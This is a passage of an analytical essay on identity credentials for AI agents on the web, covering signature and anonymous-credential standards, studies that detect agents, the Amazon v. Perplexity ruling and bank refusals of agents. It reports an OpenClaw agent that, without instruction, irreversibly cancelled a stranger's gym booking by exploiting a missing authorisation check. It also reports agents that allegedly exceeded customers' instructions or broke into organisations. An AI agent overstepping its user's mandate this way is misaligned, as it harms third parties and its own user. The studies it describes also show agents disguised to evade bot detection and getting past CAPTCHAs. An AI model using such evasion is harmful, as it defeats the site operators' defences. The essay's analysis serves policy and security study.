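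Critics worry most about who would control the allowlists. positiveblue, in *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, objects that developers have to apply to Cloudflare for a place on its list, which makes the system vendor approval rather than an internet protocol. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, considers per-request signatures the right long-term tool, but argues that Cloudflare's version lets the company both judge agents and control their access. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* is more hostile, arguing that such standards would make it far easier for websites to block lawful data collection automatically and would turn neutral protocols into a means of charging for access.

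The protocol gives Cloudflare no special role. Any site can download any key directory and apply its own rules. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, and that their document gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. Enforcement through counterparties, however, would have services refuse agents because their requests are unsigned. A small site has no time to assess thousands of unknown addresses, so it would probably use whatever list its network provider supplied. The critics are persuasive on this point, because even an open standard can leave most of the decisions to the company that maintains the default list. Registries that anyone can compile would help only if sites chose among them.

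### Free credentials on the model of Let's Encrypt

One reply to the objection is to make credentials free and automatic. Chan and colleagues had in mind Let's Encrypt, which did this for the certificates behind HTTPS. According to Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025), before 2015 getting a certificate was mostly a complex manual process and often expensive, and only 39% of page loads used HTTPS.

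It could do so because the certificate shows only that the applicant controls a domain. A program can check this in seconds, for instance by looking for a particular file that the applicant was told to place on the site. The certificate is not evidence that the site is honest, and a fraudster can get one as easily as an honest business can.

The comparison therefore holds for the weaker kind of credential. An automated service could give every hobbyist a free key directory, much as Let's Encrypt provides free certificates, and nobody would be shut out for lack of money or technical skill. But offenders could use the service too, and a site still couldn't learn from the credential who was behind an agent. Checking a person's identity takes documents and usually costs money.

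States and banks have already done that work for many people. An issuer could accept an existing digital identity, such as one held in the European Union's digital wallet, and issue agent credentials automatically. Residents of countries with such systems would then face little extra trouble. This approach would not help people elsewhere or those who want to remain anonymous.

### Anonymous Bot Authentication

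The other main reply is to let agents prove that they meet a condition without identifying themselves. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, describe a system in which an organisation called an anchor checks the owners of agents against a published policy. The policy might require a registered company or a domain name, or simply a payment of 100 dollars. The traveller's agent would use the system as follows:

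1. The traveller registers with an anchor. If they satisfy its policy, the anchor gives their software an endorsement, which is a signed statement that it can use at any number of sites.
2. On its first visit to the airline's site, the agent proves that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
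3. The airline's moderator, a server that the site or a partner runs, checks the proof and issues a credential good for a limited number of requests.
4. The agent uses this credential for its later requests until it reaches the limit.

The system has to stop an agent from repeating the second step to get more credentials, without recognising the agent. Each proof therefore includes a number that depends on the endorsement, the site's name and the current period, such as a day. If the agent tries again at the same site in the same period, the number is the same and the moderator refuses. The number is different at another site or in another period, so nobody can link those visits.

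A site that uses the system can limit how many requests each agent makes, admit only agents from anchors whose policies it accepts, and in some set-ups serve agents and people differently. It can't ban or favour a particular agent, or keep a record of what that agent has done. Rescorla and Barnes designed it this way to make it hard for sites to discriminate against individual agents. A hobbyist and a large company with the same anchor look alike to the airline, so it has to give them the same limit.

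For the same reason, the credential can't be used to hold owners responsible for what their agents do. If an agent with a valid credential commits fraud, the site can't tell the police who owns the agent. The anchor may have the owner's name on file, but it can't connect that name to the visit. It can refuse to register someone it distrusts, but it can't find out from the credentials which of its customers misbehaved.

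The system still limits volume. If a site allows each agent 1,000 requests a day, someone who wants to make a million a day needs 1,000 endorsements, which would cost 100,000 dollars at 100 dollars each. The same endorsements work at every other site that accepts the anchor, so the cost per site falls as the number of targets grows. This price could still deter mass scraping or spam, but not a one-off fraudulent transfer. A hobbyist might find 100 dollars too much for an agent that books two flights a year.

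Rescorla and Barnes concede further weaknesses. Where registration is cheap and the standards are low, one operator can collect many credentials, and two operators with different target sites can pool theirs. Some attacks, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, become harder to spot. Agents are not fully anonymous either. A site may still recognise an agent by its IP address, and a dishonest anchor could give each customer a different key to tell them apart. They also say the design has not yet had significant security analysis.

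Anonymity does not remove the problem of concentrated control either. Ideally, agents would need only a few credentials to use most of the web, which is easiest with a small number of anchors. Rescorla and Barnes compare these anchors to the certificate authorities that millions of websites rely on. A small site would not be useful as its own anchor, since agents wouldn't bother to register with it, but a network company that serves many sites could be. The company could not then follow an agent's visits through its credentials, but it would still decide who could register. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) endorses anonymous credentials and calls for an open ecosystem of them, and Meunier co-authored the architecture that Rescorla and Barnes build on.

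The two approaches suit different services. A news site that mainly wants to avoid being overloaded can accept anonymous agents and limit each one. A bank opening an account needs to know who the customer is, so it can't accept an anonymous credential. Self-run agents could therefore keep much of their anonymity on the ordinary web if services asked for identity only where a transaction required it. But services that didn't ask would be unable to trace the agents that misuse them.

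### Where the standards work stands

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Web Bot Auth. The group's history log, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* (IETF, 2025), shows that the IETF approved its charter on 23 October 2025 and expected a finished specification for authentication by 30 April 2026. The group missed that date and adopted Meunier and Major's proposal as its own draft only on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (IETF, 2026). The draft may still change, and this version expires in March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

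Anonymous Bot Authentication is at an earlier stage. As of its July 2026 version, it was a proposal by two individuals, and the group had not adopted it. The group appears to take it seriously, since the agenda for its meeting that month (IETF, 2026) gave the proposal 40 minutes, the same as the signature draft. The IETF also addresses concern about concentrated control in the group's charter, where it tells the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". The x401 specification, a separate effort led by companies, is also a draft, currently at version 0.2.0.

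The IETF's work is unlikely to produce a credential that identifies the person behind an agent. An early draft of the charter excluded authenticating end users and tracking the reputation of particular bots, and Meunier and Major's draft covers neither. The early charter also excluded techniques for distinguishing non-participating bots from other visitors, so a service that wants to refuse unsigned agents has to find its own way to recognise them.

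## Whether a service can tell an agent from a person

A rule requiring credentials only from agents depends on the argument's second premise, that a service can recognise an agent that doesn't present one. Otherwise, an owner can omit the credential and let the agent pass for a person.

Few agents identify themselves to the services they use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signs its requests. Published totals of bot traffic can miss the others because detection systems count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature (Fortune, 2026).

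### What a website receives

A website can usually use three clues to identify a visitor: the IP address, the login and any cookie, which is data the site stored in the browser on an earlier visit. When an agent works in its user's own browser, all three belong to the user. For example, if the traveller asks an agent on their laptop to change the flight to Lisbon, the agent opens the airline's site in the traveller's everyday browser, over the same home connection and already logged in. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, that an organisation may then receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals as it would from the customer.

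Asking a visitor to log in again doesn't show whether the visitor is a person or an agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) points out that a login shows that someone controls an account, and a program can use a valid password too. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from the security company Cequence. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's sites. It signed in, completed multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. To the carrier's servers, it looked like an ordinary desktop browser.

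After a browser update, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but nearly all of this traffic switched within about 48 hours. This suggested that one operator was updating a whole fleet of browsers. A single agent on a home computer would not produce this pattern.

### The FP-Agent study

A service can also examine finer technical details of the browser and how the visitor uses the page. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested whether these are enough to tell agents from people, using seven agents that can operate a web browser. Five were commercial products: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source. ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran on remote servers, and the other five ran on the researchers' computers.

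The researchers built a website, gave each visitor a separate address on it and served nothing to anyone else, so they knew which visitor had produced each record. The three tasks were booking a flight, shopping for a product and replying to a forum thread. Each agent made 1,000 attempts across the three tasks. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers and produced 546 records.

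A script on the pages collected 418 browser features, such as screen resolution and installed fonts, and 50 behavioural features describing typing, scrolling and mouse movement. The researchers used 80% of the records to train a classifier to label each visitor as a person or one of the seven agents, then tested it on the other 20%. They also repeated the training with only two of the three tasks and tested the classifier on the third. The results are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and fall when the classifier gives wrong labels or misses members of a category.

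| Features used | F1 on tasks seen in training | F1 on a task not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser features alone did worst because Atlas, Claude and Browser Use could look identical when they ran on the same computer. No agent looked identical to a student, but the students used their own machines, and Wang and colleagues warn that an agent and a person could look identical in practice. This seems especially likely when an agent works in its owner's everyday browser. Behaviour was far more revealing, and differences in typing and mouse movement were among the best signs that a visitor was not a person.

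The researchers also turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and had the agents repeat the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and was probably caught because it identifies itself. The other six agents finished their tasks, whereas FP-Agent detected all seven. The comparison favours FP-Agent, because the researchers had trained it on these agents and tasks and did not test Cloudflare's paid service. But a small site is more likely to use the free controls than to train its own classifier.

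### How well the result carries over to real sites

The classifier can only assign the categories it was trained on, so it has no label for an eighth agent. The drop to 0.63 on an unfamiliar task also matters because every real site has a different layout. Adding browser features kept the score above 0.93, but these features largely reflected the machines the agents ran on, which were the same in training and testing. The score might be lower if the same agents visited a site from thousands of unfamiliar computers.

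Detection also takes time. Accuracy levelled off after about a minute with both kinds of features, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone, by which time most agents had finished. An airline could still use the result if it waited until the payment page to decide. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, found a similar delay. Their classifier identified six agents, people and older web crawlers with 100% accuracy on their test site, but its F1 score was just above 0.6 after three requests.

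The least certain figure is how often a detector would mistake a person for an agent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow sample. People who dictate their text or navigate with a screen reader may use a page differently, and a detector trained on students could flag them as agents. The sample is also small. A fifth of 546 records is about 109, and even a detector that made no mistakes on 109 people could have a true error rate of almost 3%.

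Small error rates matter on a busy site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airline's site gets 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them from undeclared agents. If the airline used a detector that caught every agent and wrongly flagged 1% of people, it would refuse 1,000 visits from agents and 990 from people.

Later studies found that common defences fail more often than specialised classifiers. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on test sites protected by CAPTCHAs, Cloudflare's free tools and other common defences. OpenClaw got past every defence, as did Claude for Chrome with one of the two models tested. But a classifier that combined signals from the network connection and the browser told agents, older automation tools and people apart with 99.3% accuracy. Agents on a user's own machine were harder to identify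 than those in the cloud. The human visits came from only two Linux computers, which the local agents also used, so the classifier's accuracy on the general public is unknown.

Another weakness of many detectors is that they recognise only two kinds of visitor, people and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors, and three classified 30% to 39% of agents as people. When the researchers added a third category for agents, the detectors missed none. The telltale signs came from the software that operated the browser, not from the model's reasoning. An agent with an open-weight model should therefore be about as recognisable as a closed-model agent that uses the same software. But someone who runs their own agent also controls that software, while the customer of a hosted agent usually doesn't.

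Xu and Li's classifiers also sorted people, simple bots and agents with an average accuracy of 95.8% on tasks left out of their training data. Only twelve people took part in the study. Xu and Li caution that agents' traces can overlap with those of people and ordinary bots, because all three use many of the same interfaces.

According to Wang and colleagues, the agents they studied did not actively evade detection as supplied, but they expected an arms race as agents came to behave more like people. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (November 2026) reported that FP-Agent's published classifier misclassified agents as people once researchers had made the agents act more like people. Commercial tools may have the same problem. In a test by the company Resemble AI, six of them caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents (Rijo, 2026, *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*).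 Resemble AI's own product caught at least 98.8%, but the company published neither the sample size nor how often its product wrongly flags people, so the test is weak evidence for either result.

Many sites do not take part in this contest. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome sent ten kinds of automated test visitor to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten in. DataDome sells bot protection and has an interest in such findings, but the gap in protection is large.

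The second premise thus holds best for agents whose owners don't try to hide them, on sites that invest in detection. The share of agents without a valid credential that services refuse (*d* in the formula) could be high for hobbyists who use unmodified free software and low for determined offenders, but effective enforcement requires the reverse.

Recognising an agent also doesn't tell a service what the agent is for. PPC Land, describing a report by the company HUMAN Security, notes that rapid browsing followed by an automated purchase used to suggest an attack but may now come from somebody's shopping assistant.

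### Checking only the agents that declare themselves

A service that can't rely on detection has three choices, which it can combine. It can check only agents that declare themselves, ask every visitor for proof, or limit what any visitor can do.

Loosemore recommends checks for declared agents as half of his approach. The service verifies the signature of whoever runs the agent, then checks that the person's permission covers the requested action and is still valid, much as it would with a delegation token.

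A name without a signature is not enough to identify an agent. Pogorelec reports that over one week in October 2026, attackers trying stolen passwords on an online marketplace's sign-in page made 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. That was about one and a half times as many visits as Cequence counted from all genuine agents across five industries that week.

If a service requires a credential only from declared agents, people who browse for themselves would notice no difference. People who declare their agents would have to obtain a credential and risk being refused, while someone whose agent doesn't declare itself would get in as a person. The advantages of a separate agent channel could make up for this, but they give offenders no reason to declare their agents, so the requirement is mainly a way to serve cooperative agents safely.

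### Asking everyone for proof

If a service requires a credential from every visitor, it no longer needs to recognise agents, because it refuses any person or program without one. The second premise then becomes unnecessary.

This choice burdens ordinary users most. If the proof is a CAPTCHA, they lose time on every visit. Fayolle and colleagues found that OpenClaw solved the CAPTCHAs they tried, and they warn that stacking several could make a site much harder for legitimate visitors to use. If the proof is an identity check, people who use no agent face the same exclusions and loss of anonymity as agents' owners, even to look up a fare or read the news. Anonymous credentials would protect privacy better, but people would still have to get them.

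An identity check adds little burden where a service already identifies its customers, as a bank does, but it shows who is responsible for a visit, not who is acting. A customer can pass the check and then hand the browser to an agent. This may not matter if the service only wants someone to hold to account. It matters more if the account has been stolen, because a check at login does little against an intruder who takes over afterwards. HUMAN Security found that attempts to abuse accounts after a legitimate login more than quadrupled in 2025, to an average of 402,000 for each of HUMAN's customers.

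### Limiting the action, whoever performs it

The other half of Loosemore's approach applies whether or not a visitor declares itself. He advises organisations not to rely on detecting agents, and to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a person is using it. Before any action with serious consequences, the service should apply limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for the person to confirm. Afterwards, it should issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the action.

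The airline could cap what an account spends in a day, ask the traveller to confirm any change to the name on a ticket, and allow a few hours to reverse a cancellation. These rules would apply equally to the traveller, the traveller's agent and a thief with the traveller's password.

An incident involving OpenClaw illustrates the advantage. According to Holistic AI (2026), an Australian man asked his agent to book a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list, so he asked whether it could move him up. The agent found that the gym's booking system did not check who was entitled to cancel a reservation. Without being told to remove anyone, it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list and moved its user up. The action could not be reversed. A credential would probably not have prevented this, because the man had an ordinary reason to use the system and could have provided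 a credential. A rule that members may cancel only their own bookings would have stopped the agent, and an undo button would have allowed the cancellation to be reversed.

Such limits burden everyone, but only at certain moments. Of 281,627 agent visits that Cequence sampled in October 2026, 85% only read pages or compared products. About one in seven booked, bought, signed in or managed an account. Cequence advises services to save the extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. Even so, a spending cap could stop a parent from buying five tickets at once, and repeated confirmations are tiresome for anyone and an obstacle for people who find such steps difficult. They also make having an agent less convenient.

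A confirmation works only if the question reaches the person. An agent that manages its owner's email might receive the question and answer it, so the service needs a channel that the agent can't use. Confirmation mainly protects the account holder. It can stop an agent that has misunderstood its instructions, but a fraudster will approve what their own agent is doing. Caps and reversals still help against fraud because they don't depend on the owner's honesty. They may not raise the share of harmful attempts that fail, but they can reduce the loss from each one that succeeds.

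Loosemore takes early payment schemes as a sign that a signed instruction, a restricted means of payment and a proper record can work together, but he doesn't know whether the same will be true of benefits, health or housing. Limits on single actions also do little to control the total number of actions. One Dutch municipality received 400% more objections to its property-tax valuations after a commercial AI platform began filing them. Each objection may be legitimate and within every limit, but officials still have to answer them all.

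## Whether services may refuse agents, and whether they want to

The argument's third premise is that a service that has recognised an agent is free to turn it away and would rather do so than make a sale. A website can block software by technical means without anyone's permission. It needs the law when the software gets past the block, and the leading American case on that is Amazon v. Perplexity.

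### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Comet includes an agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through its user's account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Naming the Assistant in the User-Agent line would have let Amazon recognise and block it, but Perplexity declined to do so.

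Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It accused the company of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop when asked, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported. The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (an order that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that she thought Amazon likely to win because Amazon itself had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. SiliconANGLE's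 *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported that the court suspended the injunction within about a week, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) says it never took effect.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. But on 4 August the panel, which included Tung, vacated the injunction and sent the case back to the district court, where Amazon can still pursue its claims. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

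### Why the user is the one who accesses the site

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and so obtained information and caused at least 5,000 dollars of loss within a year. The appeal turned on the word "accessed", and so on how Comet works:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product, and the browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon.
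2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser follows them and requests the next page from Amazon.

Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer. The court read the CFAA as covering access by a person and held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The California law defines access more broadly, but Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the claim under it failed for the same reason. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for browsing with an AI tool.

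Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable. The company gathered people's social media accounts in one place. With its users' consent, it took data from password-protected Facebook profiles and used Facebook to send promotional messages, even after Facebook told it to stop. The court in the Amazon case saw a difference, because Power Ventures' own systems had caused the messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

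The holding is narrow. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs), as well as whether a company would be liable if its agent had more autonomy or its servers contacted the website directly. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the court judged only who was likely to win.

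### What the ruling implies for a self-run agent

With a self-run agent, the user's machine also does Perplexity's share of the work. If the traveller runs OpenClaw with a model on their own laptop, no company receives the page or sends back instructions. By the court's reasoning, the traveller is even more clearly the one accessing the airline's site. None of the parties the airline could then sue is a promising defendant.

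| Possible defendant | How it is involved | Main obstacle for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner | Accesses the site and accepts its terms | Hard to find if dishonest, rarely worth suing if honest |
| The maker of the agent software | Published a program | Plays no part in the visit |
| The developer of the model | Published a file | Plays no part in the visit |
| An inference company, if the owner uses one | Returns the model's instructions | Resembles Perplexity, and deals only with the owner's computer |

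The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. So the airline could sue the traveller for breach of contract if its terms ban agents. It could also sue for trespass to chattels, which here means interfering with the airline's servers. Such claims have worked against companies. LinkedIn failed to stop the data firm hiQ under the CFAA, but the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in 2022 with a judgment against hiQ for 500,000 dollars and a permanent injunction. An agent that books two flights a year does far less damage, and an airline that sued over it would not recover its legal costs. Closing the traveller's account is cheaper and doesn't require going to court. Terms of service are also unlikely to deter a fraudster who has already risked prison.

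It is unclear whether the airline could use the CFAA against the owner. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, raises the same question about Perplexity's users and leaves it open. The court's concern about criminalising ordinary users weighs against such a claim, as does the Ninth Circuit's earlier ruling in the hiQ case that access "without authorization" does not apply to public web pages, because access to them is not restricted. Using an agent only to read published fares therefore probably does not violate the CFAA.

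Ropes & Gray infers from the Supreme Court's reading of the CFAA that the law best protects data behind clear technical barriers, such as authentication. If an airline required a credential from every visitor, an agent's use of a forged one would look much more like unauthorized access than its use of its owner's valid password. The law would then give stronger support to a service that checks everyone than to one that tries to pick out agents.

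Autonomy creates another gap because the CFAA requires intent. At the June hearing, another judge on the panel, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has any. Suppose that an American's self-run agent cancelled a stranger's booking without being told to, as the Australian gym-goer's did. The owner might not have intended the access, and the agent is a tool, so perhaps nobody "intentionally" accessed the gym's system. A contract can close this gap. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make whoever uses an agent responsible for its errors, including actions the user did not intend.

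### Amazon's block of Muse

The ruling did not oblige Amazon to admit anyone, and within weeks Amazon was blocking a much larger company's agent. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, on 8 September 2026. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported on 20 September that Amazon had blocked it. Users who send Muse to Amazon now get a warning that the agent is not authorised.

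Amazon says it asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse and Meta declined. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon says Muse captures customers' login details and shops without disclosing that it is an agent or whose it is. Amazon wants such software to operate openly and respect a store's decision not to take part.

Meta replies that Muse itself never sees passwords or payment details, which are kept in separate secure storage, and that the user approves every purchase. Both accounts could be true, since Muse can use a stored password without the model seeing it. The difficulty for Amazon, according to Daodu (2026) in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, is that these safeguards operate inside Muse. Amazon can't check who is buying or whether that person agreed.

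Amazon's legal position may also be stronger here than against Perplexity. Muse runs on a virtual machine, in effect a rented computer, in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It opens web pages in its own browser, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. So Meta's machines contact Amazon directly, which is one of the facts the Ninth Circuit said might change the outcome. American hacking law may therefore help services more against hosted agents, which a company can already monitor and stop, than against self-run ones.

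Amazon has a commercial motive for refusing agents as well as a security one. It earned 68 billion dollars from advertising last year, about a tenth of its total revenue. Much of that came from sponsored listings, which an agent has no reason to linger over. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with adverts (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity had an obvious interest in that argument, but Amazon's conduct lends it some support. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* lists AI shopping agents among Amazon's own recent moves to win back customers who now start their searches on Google.

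Amazon also tells crawlers from Meta, Google, Huawei, Mistral and others to stay away, according to Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more*. It does this in robots.txt, a file that lists the bots a site doesn't want. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file is not legally binding, so a bot can ignore it.

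### JPMorgan's ban

A bank has more to lose from a bad agent than a shop does. On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. A spokesperson told Hong (2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*) that the bank turns away third-party agents when it detects them trying to log in with customers' details. The bank's terms of use had been milder and allowed agents that identified themselves, labelled their traffic and answered truthfully when asked whether they were human, though the bank kept the right to block any of them.

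The words "when it detects them" matter because agents can go undetected. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported nine days after Dimon spoke that unvetted agents were accessing accounts at US banks, and named JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley among the banks trying to contain the risk. Some agents had apparently exceeded their customers' instructions, but EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify this.

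JPMorgan makes an exception for open banking providers, companies that pass on account data with the customer's permission. Muse uses one of them, Plaid, to show its users their balances and transactions. JPMorgan and Plaid reached a deal over such data in 2025, after the bank complained about the load. Data companies were collecting customers' data several times a day, even when the customer wasn't using the app, according to an internal memo quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). The exception suits companies that can negotiate with a bank, but someone running an agent at home has no such deal and would need to go through a company that does.

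Other financial firms admit agents but restrict what they can do. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The assistants can analyse a portfolio and prepare trades, but the customer has to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

Refusals may already be encouraging agents to identify themselves, as Chan and colleagues predicted when they proposed making access depend on an ID. When Hong asked Meta what would happen to Muse's financial features if more banks followed JPMorgan, the company pointed to Poppy, a protocol it is building with the customer-service company Sierra. Poppy covers how a personal agent identifies itself to a business and gets its customer's permission. But Meta has a large product to protect, and a refusal puts the same pressure on a hobbyist only if they can get a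 credential that the service would accept.

### Why refusals need not track danger

Amazon is unusual among shops in objecting to an AI shopping agent. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* cites research from September 2025 in which most merchants welcomed shopping through AI, as long as they kept control of their dealings with customers. Few of the factors that shops and banks weigh when deciding whether to refuse agents depend on how dangerous a particular agent is.

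| Consideration | Favours | Does it depend on the agent's danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and liability | Refusing | Yes, but only for losses the service bears |
| Load on servers | Refusing | No, it depends on the number of requests |
| Advertising income | Refusing | No |
| Control of the customer relationship | Refusing | No |
| Sales and customer demand | Admitting | No |
| Competitors that admit agents | Admitting | No |

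Suppose, with invented numbers, that all agents are harmless and that a shop earns 2 dollars on each order and another 3 dollars from the adverts a customer sees while browsing. A customer who comes in person is worth 5 dollars, and one who sends an agent is worth 2. If the shop refuses agents, some of the customers who use them will come in person and the rest will go elsewhere. Refusal pays as long as fewer than 60% of them leave, because the 40% who stay would bring in as much as all of them did through agents. A dominant store could expect to keep most of them, but a small shop with many competitors could not. If the small shop also had no advertising income, it would lose money by refusing agents if even one customer left.

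Suppose a shop carries no adverts and makes a profit of 5 dollars on each prepaid phone card it sells. An agent orders a hundred cards for a gang that makes scam calls, and the payment is valid. The victims may lose thousands of dollars, but the shop bears none of that loss and earns 500 dollars. Unless the shop has a legal duty or fears for its reputation, it has a commercial interest in admitting the agent.

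A bank has more reason to refuse an agent that tries to empty its customers' accounts, because the bank may have to cover the loss. Even then, refusal may miss the worst cases, because agents that break in don't ask for admission. Hong cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, about a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them.

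The third premise therefore holds mainly for services that bear the losses themselves or can afford to lose the business. In the formula, *g* (the share of attempts that end up at a service that demands credentials) will be higher for theft from bank accounts than for harms to outsiders.

### Whether the law should require checks

The phone-card shop meets one of Kraakman's conditions for imposing a duty on a gatekeeper, because it has too little reason of its own to prevent the misconduct. A duty on all such shops would also protect the careful ones, because customers could no longer take their agents to a laxer competitor.

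The CFAA does not impose such a duty. It gives services a claim against intruders but lets services admit whom they like. Banks must already verify their customers' identities, but that requirement covers the person who opens an account, not the software that later operates it. After the ruling, Cooley and Ropes & Gray advised websites on contracts and technical barriers and mentioned no obligation to check an agent's credentials. Ropes & Gray reports growing interest in federal and state legislation on AI agents. Such laws could oblige services to check agents or give services a better claim against agents that ignore a refusal.

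Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity in the appeal. They argued against stretching hacking law and did not address a duty to check credentials, but many of their objections would apply to one. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that journalists and researchers can often investigate large platforms only with automated tools. Both groups feared that holding Perplexity liable would expose those people to penalties too. The Knight Institute called the ruling a win for "user control" and for independent journalism.

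EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and the open-model group EleutherAI joined, describes two investigations that used automated software. Reporters at ProPublica used software that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that the store's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers studying Airbnb used automated browsers to send hosts inquiries that differed only in the guest's name, and found that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Neither investigation would have worked if the software had been required to identify its operator, because the platform or the hosts could have treated it differently.

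The EFF also worries about competition. Airlines and other companies have used hacking law against comparison tools for over twenty years, and in 2020 Facebook threatened the makers of a browser that changed how its site looked. If companies can forbid software they don't want, they could also block password managers and the screen readers that blind people rely on. Requiring companies to check credentials would give them a respectable reason for exclusions they already wanted to make.

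In his comments on the ruling, Goldman sees no easy answer. Website operators need a right to refuse access to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim a broader right than they need. If operators rely more on contracts to keep software out, people could incur serious liability by visiting a site without first studying its terms.

These objections are strongest for public pages, where an agent might investigate something or compare prices and a single visit can do little harm. They are much weaker for opening an account or moving a large sum, where the customer has usually already given a name. Chan and colleagues suggested a legal requirement for large transfers.

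The wording of such a duty would matter as much as its scope. If a law fined services for serving agents without credentials, their safest response would be to demand proof from everyone. A law that required proof for particular transactions, whether a person or an agent carried them out, would at least limit that burden to those transactions.

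## Payment networks and stablecoins

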